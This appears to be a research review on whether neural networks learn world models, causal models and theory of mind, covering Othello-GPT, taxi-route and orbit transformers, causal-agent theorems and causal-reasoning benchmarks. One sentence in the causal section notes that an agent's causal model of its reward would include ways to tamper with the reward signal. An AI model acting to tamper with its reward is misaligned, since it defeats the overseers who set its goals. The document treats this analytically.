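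Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal state to represent boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest part of the evidence because the network can't have seen such boards in training. They chose their edits to change the probe's reading, rather than to produce the moves they hoped to see, which largely avoids the circularity Richens and colleagues warn about.

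The result holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but most sequences leave some doubt about what is producing them. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and keeps repeating this cycle. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. If the first digit they see is a 1, it could be the fixed 1 or a random 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next digit therefore has a 2/3 chance of being the random one and a 1/3 chance of being the fixed 0. If it is also a 1, it must be the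 random one, and a 0 must come next.

A list of such probabilities is called a *belief state*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for updating it as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the probability of each hidden state, and x is the latest token. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

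To predict such a process, a network needs a copy of the machine and also has to work out which state the machine is in. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Earlier mathematical work shows that if such a network predicts as well as possible, its summary must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future. Two belief states can give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones, so the network has to distinguish them. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that this also holds for transformers, which process many tokens in parallel.

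The researchers first tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations at each position to the triangle. The mapped points formed the same fractal, even for the 80% of inputs left out when fitting the map. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed into the centre.

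Mess3 can't be used to test whether the network represents more than its next-token forecasts, because the process's belief states closely match those forecasts. A second process allows this test because many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next token. It produces two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-token forecasts explained only 31%. Training on next-token prediction had therefore led the network to keep information that becomes useful only later. No single layer held all of this information, so the researchers had to combine the activations of every layer to recover it.

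A transformer built by hand can solve the second process without encoding beliefs linearly, so the success of a linear map is a finding about what training produces. Follow-up work found the same geometry in recurrent networks. But Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions would change, so the evidence that the network uses them is weaker than for Othello. Their processes also had at most five hidden states. Natural language would need far more states than a network has activations, so a language model could hold only a compressed version of its beliefs.

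### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well without an accurate model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in New York. The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but each training example contained only a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW".

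One network was trained on shortest taxi routes, one on slightly varied shortest routes, and one on random walks. All three gave valid directions for 96–99% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether each predicted move is legal is too easy a test. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

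Their harder test, called *compression*, compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a consistent map should accept the same onward directions after both. A perfect score is 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied shortest routes scored 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. Adding random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone don't explain the network's errors.

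The weaknesses affected navigation when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of the first network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still gave valid directions 97% of the time when half the turns were detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined these networks' internals and concluded instead that the random-walk network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position. To test whether the network uses the map, they edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. The network chose the correct last turn from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

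They also checked whether the network encodes streets, meaning which intersection each turn leads to. A probe correctly predicted the next intersection for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of the probe's training. The table lists these results with the earlier ones. Its third column uses a strict measure, the share of intersections that the researchers could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time.

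| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections reliably identified | Next intersection correct | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 13% | 24% | 69% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 17% | 12% | 52% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89% | 99% |

The random-walk network sometimes misidentifies the taxi's location because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When a taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. They had not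 changed the network's map, so some of the errors must have come from misidentifying the taxi's location on it.

In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the network had placed both taxis at the correct intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test. The failures came from the long, unusual rides that the test creates. A low compression score therefore doesn't show that a network has no map.

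The original criticism still applies to the other two networks. The network that is best at finding shortest routes has a very poor map. It has a kind of compass that points towards the destination, which may explain how it does well on ordinary trips. Comparing it with the random-walk network doesn't isolate the effect of route type, because the random-walk network had many more weights and trained on about 40 times as much data. But the network trained on varied shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network and had over a third as much data, and its map was no better than the smaller shortest-route network's.

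Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter more than how well a network performs its task. A driver who only takes the best route never learns where most wrong turns lead. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games usually failed to treat different openings the same way when they led to the same board. There were also far fewer championship games, so the amount of training data may again explain part of the difference.

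*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening each layer hardly helped. The paper also describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small networks trained on random walks, this extra task raised the share of correctly predicted next intersections from 82% to 95%.

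### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

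Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented Newton's law should learn this easily, but this network's force predictions for planets in our own solar system were poor even after training on 1% of the correct answers.

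The researchers repeated the test on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

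*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in the network's representation of space, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

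Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. With the last 100 positions as input, the network learned Kepler's solution. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions as input, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

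The result with two positions is less surprising than it looks. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms just continue the planet's last step. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force in order to predict the third. The probes don't show that this network would apply Newton's law to a new task, which was what the original study tested.

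With 100 positions, the ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions than the force, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Training on prediction alone therefore did not favor Newton's solution. A larger network or more orbits of the same kind might not change this, but a task that requires the force might, such as predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

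### Bags of heuristics

The taxi and orbit studies support the sceptical view that networks learn a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many narrow rules that each work in particular situations. Vafa and colleagues note that other researchers have found such rules in Othello-GPT and in a language model doing arithmetic.

One neuron in Othello-GPT responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owns the discs, but neurons in later layers correct its mistakes. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. A transformer with eight layers can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, as a person would, so many local rules working in parallel may be the best method available.

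These rules explain how the network computes the board. Even if each rule is fallible, together they can produce an accurate record of it. The stronger objection to a world model is that the rules might go straight from the list of moves to the next move, without representing the board in between. The editing experiments count against this. Changing one square in the network's internal record corrected its predictions for all the moves that depend on that square, even on boards that could not occur in a legal game. This would not happen if the network had no shared record of the board.

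Late in the game, the network may use both its record of the board and a simpler rule. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer, before its record of the board was fully correct. By then most of the board is full and many of the remaining squares are legal, so a simple rule may be enough. But editing the record late in the game still changed the predictions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

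Othello networks did worse when Vafa and colleagues gave them new tasks. They trained each network further on small datasets where the right answer depended only on the board, then checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as an identical network without the earlier Othello training (0.71), although some other designs did benefit from that training. Networks trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves, which were all that their original task required.

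Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi network, but it didn't replace the map. Early in training, the network grouped intersections by their legal turns, and it later learned to tell the intersections in each group apart. The grouping then helped prevent illegal moves, since a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns can still make a legal move.

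Defenders of world models can reply that a partial model is still a model. Zhu points out that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A subway map gets distances and directions wrong but correctly shows which station comes next. This reply is reasonable if they specify which changes the model can predict. Otherwise any network that predicts anything would count. The random-walk taxi network encodes where nearly every turn leads, so it has a world model in this report's sense. The shortest-route network encodes this for only a quarter of turns, which is too few to qualify even though it gives good directions. The orbit network can predict the motion of undisturbed planets, but the experiments don't show that it could predict the effect of a push.

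The two views lead to different predictions. If Othello-GPT relies on local rules, its rare mistakes should cluster on unusual patterns of discs. If a network has a model it can use for any purpose, a little training should adapt the network to new questions about the same world. Othello-GPT passes tests of legal moves on unfamiliar boards but does poorly on new questions, so it does have a model, but one closely tied to the task it was trained on.

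### Language models and trained agents

These tests are harder to run on large language models because nobody has a complete description of the world behind their training text. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on the compression test. The best of the eight models tested scored 0.53. These models are now old, and the taxi results show that a low score doesn't rule out an accurate internal model. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that language models can build a representation of something described in their input and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

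Agents trained by reinforcement learning are a closer match to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, but their experiment used agents with a built-in model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban without a built-in model. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

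Linear probes could read the agent's plan from its activations, including the route it would walk and the directions it would push each box. When the researchers edited these activations, the agent followed the edited plan. The plans improved when the agent had extra computing steps before its first move. It seemed to build them by searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets, dropping routes that did not work.

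To reject a route that won't work, the agent needs some information about what pushing a box does, although nobody had trained it to predict the results of its moves. The network's design helped, because its activations were laid out in a grid like the puzzle and it repeated its calculations several times before each move. The experiment shows that training on reward alone can produce planning in a network well suited to it, in a game with fixed rules.

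## Causal understanding

Predicting how a push would affect a planet takes causal understanding, which a network may not need to learn if it is trained only on undisturbed orbits.

### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- *Association* is about what one observation indicates about another. Yellow fingers make it more likely that someone has lung disease.
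- *Intervention* is about what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Scrubbing the fingers clean won't protect the lungs.
- *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether this patient would have fallen ill without smoking.

Knowing the answers at one level generally isn't enough to answer questions at the next. Suppose a machine has two warning lights, X and Y. Each is on (1) half the time and off (0) the other half, and both are in the same state 80% of the time.

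| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 0 | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps X comes on at random and Y copies it 80% of the time, or Y comes on at random and X copies it. Both produce exactly this table, so no amount of watching the lights can show which is true.

Suppose an engineer now forces X on. If X drives Y, Y will be on with probability 0.8. If Y drives X, forcing X on doesn't affect Y, which will be on with probability 0.5. Pearl writes the probability that Y is on when X is forced on as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), to distinguish it from P(Y = 1 | X = 1), which is 0.8 in both cases. A hidden component could also drive both lights. If each light copied it about 89% of the time, the table would be the same, and Y would still be on with probability 0.5 when X was forced on.

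A network trained to predict one light from the other would reach the same loss in all three cases, so learning which case is true would not lower its loss.

### What adapting to change requires

An agent that has to cope with interventions on its environment does have an incentive to learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that stays near-optimal under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

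A causal model here has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and specifies the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some or none of the variables and makes one decision. Its score depends on the decision and the variables. Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable at one value, shifting or flipping its values, or picking one of several such changes at random. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a delivery rover that learned its job in mild city weather and then has to work somewhere with different friction and visibility.

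The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. If its regret is zero after every possible change, an observer can work out the exact causal model from its decisions. If its regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model whose errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret. This model may leave out weak causal links but won't contain false ones.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

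- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment. Diagnosing a patient fits this assumption, but treating one doesn't.
- The agent copes with changes to every variable that matters for its score, including those it can't see.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The environment isn't so finely balanced that a cause has no effect on the average score. Such environments exist, but the probability of drawing one at random is zero.
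- The observer knows how the score depends on the decision and the variables.

The first assumption excludes most robots and game-playing agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

The warning lights can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether Y is on, without seeing either light. The observer wants to know p, the probability that Y is on when someone forces X on. The observer tells the agent that an engineer will force X on and, with probability 1 − q, will also force Y off. Y will then be on with probability qp, so the agent should guess "on" only if qp is above one half. As the observer raises q from 0 to 1, an optimal agent switches its guess at

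q = 1/(2p)

If X drives Y, p is 0.8 and the agent switches at 0.625. If Y drives X, p is 0.5 and the agent never has a reason to prefer "on". An observer who sees where the agent switches can therefore calculate p. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.1 points, it could switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, which puts p between 0.73 and 0.89, still far enough above 0.5 to show that X drives Y.

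With more variables, the observer fixes all but one to find out which ones directly affect the one left free. The observer starts with the direct causes of the score and works backwards. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition from the agent's side. To control its score despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the score's causes affect the score, then what affects those causes, and so on. If the score comes from a reward signal, these causes include anything that could be used to tamper with the signal.

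An agent can choose well by knowing only how its decisions will affect the score, so it is surprising that those decisions also reveal how hidden variables affect one another. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse: an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make near-optimal decisions after any such change. Learning to adapt therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

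They tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden on-off variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. The simulated agent made the best decision except when the worse one was within its regret limit, when it chose at random. Even with a limit of 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the method found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

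The researchers calculated these agents' decisions from the true model instead of training the agents. The simulation therefore shows that an observer can recover a causal model from imperfect decisions, but not that agents learn one in training. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. For example, an agent that had only watched the warning lights, for however long, could not reliably adapt when an engineer forced one on. No real agent copes with every change to every variable. The researchers expect that coping with fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they haven't proved how much.

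### New goals and new environments

The 2025 world-model theorem applies to agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in the same one.

Suppose the machine has a reset button, and each press sets both lights according to the probabilities in the table. If an agent's goal is to get both lights on, each press has a 40% chance of success. If its goal is to get X on and Y off, the chance is 10%. The agent can plan perfectly for any such goal from the table alone, without knowing which light affects the other.

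Then a technician jams X on, and the agent has one press to get Y on. It can use this machine or another one, where Y comes on 65% of the time. If X drives Y, this machine is better, because Y will come on 80% of the time. If not, Y will come on only 50% of the time, and the agent should use the other machine. The agent can't tell from the table which machine is better.

A table of what each action leads to contains some causal knowledge. Nayebi shows that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, an agent with low average regret must encode the approximate effects of its own actions. If the agent had a button that jammed X, its table would include the result of pressing it. The table leaves out how variables that change at the same moment affect one another. This matters only when something other than the agent's usual actions changes one of those variables. Training tasks that vary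 only the goal therefore give an agent less reason to learn causes than tasks that also vary how the world works.

### What would have happened

Even perfect knowledge of interventions doesn't determine counterfactuals. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) explains that data can't show them directly, because anyone who takes one of two possible actions sees only that action's outcome. Nayebi proved that knowing the exact outcome probabilities for both actions is generally not enough to say what would have happened after the action not taken.

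Suppose X does drive Y, and both lights are off. Whether Y would have been on if X had been on depends on the mechanism, even between machines that respond to every intervention with the same probabilities. In one machine, a fault makes Y do the opposite of X 20% of the time. Since both lights are off, there was no fault, and Y would certainly have been on. Another machine uses one random circuit to set Y when X is on and a separate one when X is off. The second circuit's output gives no information about what the first would have done, so the probability that Y would have been on is 80%. Other mechanisms that fit the same intervention probabilities could make it as low as 75%.

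The uncertainty can be much greater. If half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it, the drug might do nothing, or it might save half of them and kill the other half. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting survivors in a trial that gives each patient either the drug or a placebo.

Answering questions about what would have happened after a different action requires knowing the mechanism, including how chance would have affected both the actual outcome and the alternative. This is easier when each action has only one possible result. In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can work out the position a different move would have produced. Where chance matters, an agent could perform perfectly on every task about the results of future actions and still be wrong about what would have happened.

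### Learning causes by reading

A language model can't force a light on during pretraining. Pearl argued that any system that only optimises a property of observed data stays at the level of association. This is true of someone who only watches the two lights, but text also records interventions, in laboratory reports, repair manuals and accounts of how programmers found bugs. If an engineer forces X on and writes down what happened, the result is still experimental evidence for anyone who reads it.

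Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network could learn to find causes in this way. They used random causal models with five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. They trained the network only to imitate records of the expert, so it never set any variables itself during training.

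In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network run its own experiments in new environments where D was on the strongest path to E. When asked to maximise E, it got close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. The network also needed to experiment during testing, because observing was not enough.

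Another version had ten variables and a cue that showed which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen. It had learned a procedure for finding causes, which it could apply to causes that weren't in its training data.

Explanations helped even when the data were ambiguous. In one task, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so networks couldn't learn from the reward which of these mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the odd shape when a different object stood out in each feature. Explanations of this kind are common in human writing, and a language model may learn things about causes from them that it couldn't learn from the events it reads about.

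Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of experiments to find which feature earned a reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of two features, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then find the answer in a new case where a third feature earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

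These results show that passive training can lead to causal skill. They are weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, because the networks imitated an expert that experimented almost perfectly on small systems. Most text contains far fewer experiments, and many of its causal claims are wrong.

### Causal parrots

A language model might also answer causal questions by repeating what people have written about causes. For example, it could answer that smoking causes cancer because that sentence appeared many times in its training data. *Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues, gave this objection its name. Lampinen and colleagues quote a version from Willig and colleagues, who held that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and so won't generalise.

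To keep models from relying on recall, Jin and colleagues released CLadder (2023), a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

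Scores have risen a great deal since then. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%, while GPT-5.5 got 94.7% when it could reason before answering. GPT-5.5 also scored 95.2% on an older set of questions whose causal relations contradict common sense, a result that reciting facts about the real world can't explain.

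But the program that writes the questions leaves shortcuts in them. Many questions about the effect of an intervention can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model, on features such as question length and whether the first number is larger than the second, and it got 86.8% right. Language models may have learned the same shortcuts, because CLadder questions have been public for years. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked.

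They then removed information from the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation were missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely using superficial patterns learned from CLadder data.

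Their scores on different types of question fit this explanation less well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with reasoning switched on for both language models.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

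Collider bias is a misleading correlation between two causes that appears when people look only at cases selected for their shared effect. In CLadder, the answer to a collider bias question depends only on whether the question contains a "not". A model that had learned the program's quirks should find these questions easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of them wrong. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the random forest did no better than chance, so its shortcuts can't explain how both language models got more than 93% right.

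The small drop after removing the graph is also ambiguous. If a model can usually guess the right answer from the remaining numbers, it may do well without the graph even if it uses the graph when it has one. A better test would pair questions with the same numbers but different graphs, so that the right answers differ. The two machines with warning lights would make one such pair, since a model that ignored which light drives the other would be wrong about one of them.

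Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched on, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. This counts against a general counterfactual skill, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, which is odd given how much they differ on CLadder. The researchers asked for one-word answers, and a model that nearly always gave the same word would also score about 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench seems to contain similar shortcuts.

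Other recent tests that Clarke and colleagues cite also suggest that models' causal skills are uneven. In a 2025 test by Maasch and colleagues, every model except o1 got worse as the problems became more complex. Also in 2025, Du and colleagues found that models drew different conclusions from statistical problems depending on the labels used.

### Open-ended questions

Counterfactual questions outside benchmarks rarely come with a graph and a list of probabilities. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended questions from public websites and rewrote them. They give the example of asking what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They asked six leading models to explain the consequences and used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers.

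Half of each model's final score was the share of causal links in its answers that the answers themselves clearly supported. The other half depended on criteria written for each question, such as whether the answer kept to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56.

These scores don't measure how often the models were right. The half about causal links checks whether an answer states each link clearly, so a clearly stated but false link can count as supported. Many of the answers can't be checked, because nobody can observe, for example, a world without smartphones. The marker was also an earlier version of the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score. On causal links, GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 for science and technology but 57.4 for history and society.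 It may have learned the mechanisms better in science, or scientific explanations may be easier to set out link by link.

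## Theory of mind

When people are involved, the effects of a change depend on who knows about it. In the detective story, emptying the desk doesn't stop the secretary from searching it, because the secretary doesn't know that the will is gone.

### Why training would reward it

Most text is by people and about people, so a model that predicts text has to predict how people act on their beliefs. Suppose a story continues "The secretary went straight to the". A model that tracks only where the will actually is might give "desk" a probability of 10%, while one that also tracks where the secretary thinks it is might give it 90%. If the next word is "desk", the second model's loss on it is about 3.2 bits lower.

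Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that theory of mind can help to predict rare behaviour, for which there are few past examples to copy. But a model may have to learn theory of mind from examples too, and Cuzzolin calls it an open question how far theory of mind can then make up for missing ones.

In games, an opponent's next move depends on what it believes about the other player, so a player's best move can depend on what the opponent expects. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and the opponent bets. Calling costs one chip and wins three if the opponent is bluffing, so calling is profitable if the opponent bets with every king and more than a third of its jacks. But bluffing with a jack is profitable only if the opponent expects the player to call with fewer than a third of queens.

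*Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) describes reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think". Real players stop after a few levels of this reasoning. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) points out that, to respond optimally, a player then has to estimate how many levels the opponent uses.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a simple way to do this. A level-0 player follows a basic rule or moves at random, and each higher level responds as well as possible to the levels below. After m rounds in which the opponent played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the estimate of the average level is

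λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

where a/b is the estimate before the first round. If a is 3 and b is 2, the first estimate is 1.5. After three rounds at levels 2, 3 and 2, it rises to 2.

A player doesn't always need such estimates. Kuhn poker has a fixed mixture of bluffs and calls that no opponent can exploit, and a player could learn it through self-play without modelling the opponent. Modelling the opponent improves on this strategy only against players who make mistakes, such as bluffing too often. It matters more in negotiations and other games where players can gain by cooperating, because the best move depends more on who the other player is.

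### Beliefs as hidden states

Another agent's belief is a hidden state of the environment, since it affects what happens next but nobody can observe it directly. Nayebi's result about memory should therefore apply to beliefs as it does to identical-looking corridors. Suppose the victim moves the will to the safe in two stories, but the secretary sees this only in the first. To predict well where the secretary will look in each story, an agent has to remember something that distinguishes them.

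An agent that tracks hidden states does not necessarily have a theory of mind. It could remember that the secretary was in the room without connecting this to what the secretary will say or whom they will suspect.

No published theorem seems to show directly that a capable agent must model other minds. The closest result is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), where Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that a certain kind of idealised agent will have theory of mind. Each agent treats itself as part of the world, so it predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's. It starts by giving some probability to every computable world, including worlds that contain agents like itself. Such agents can come to predict one another consistently, through any number of levels of "I think that you think". But no real computer could run them exactly, and the proof doesn't show whether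 an agent could do well without modelling others.

A model can also predict behaviour without inferring beliefs and goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. They use a language model to write short programs that could have produced an agent's past actions, and a statistical procedure to give more weight to the programs that fit those actions best. The method's predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of other methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals. The method also predicted human players' moves in a simple building game as accurately as people did.

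Some of the agents in these tests were themselves simple programs, which favours the method. Scripts should also work best for routine behaviour. For example, a script for searching a desk doesn't predict what the secretary will do after overhearing that the will is in the safe.

Behaviour also leaves a lot of doubt about what somebody believes. A person who walks past a café may think it is closed or may not want coffee. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who chose between 24 destinations and wrongly believed some of them were closed. They trained a network with the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires as labels, and made it use its estimates of these to predict where each pedestrian was going. It predicted destinations about as well as a similar network that was trained with the same labels but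 didn't have to base its predictions on such estimates.

Explicit beliefs were useful because the researchers could change them. When they edited the network's estimate so that the pedestrian believed a place was closed, the network predicted fewer visits there. A model may therefore predict ordinary behaviour well without representing beliefs, and need to represent them only to predict how somebody will act after learning something new.

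### When reasoning about others spreads

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara et al., 2024) studies when evolution would favour agents that reason about others. Its agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns to "take" or "postpone". Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger share of a pot, while postponing doubles the pot and passes the turn to the other player. For example, if the pot is 10 coins and the taker gets 80%, a player who takes now earns 8 coins. A player who postpones earns only 4 if the opponent then takes, but can earn 32 by taking on their next turn if the opponent postpones too.

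According to a later summary in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a step t at which it first intends to take, and a number k of levels of reasoning. With k = 0 it simply takes at step t. With k = 1 it assumes its opponent will take at t, so it does best to take one step earlier. With k = 2 it assumes its opponent reasons like a k = 1 agent, and so on. At each level, it may miscalculate by one step. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more.

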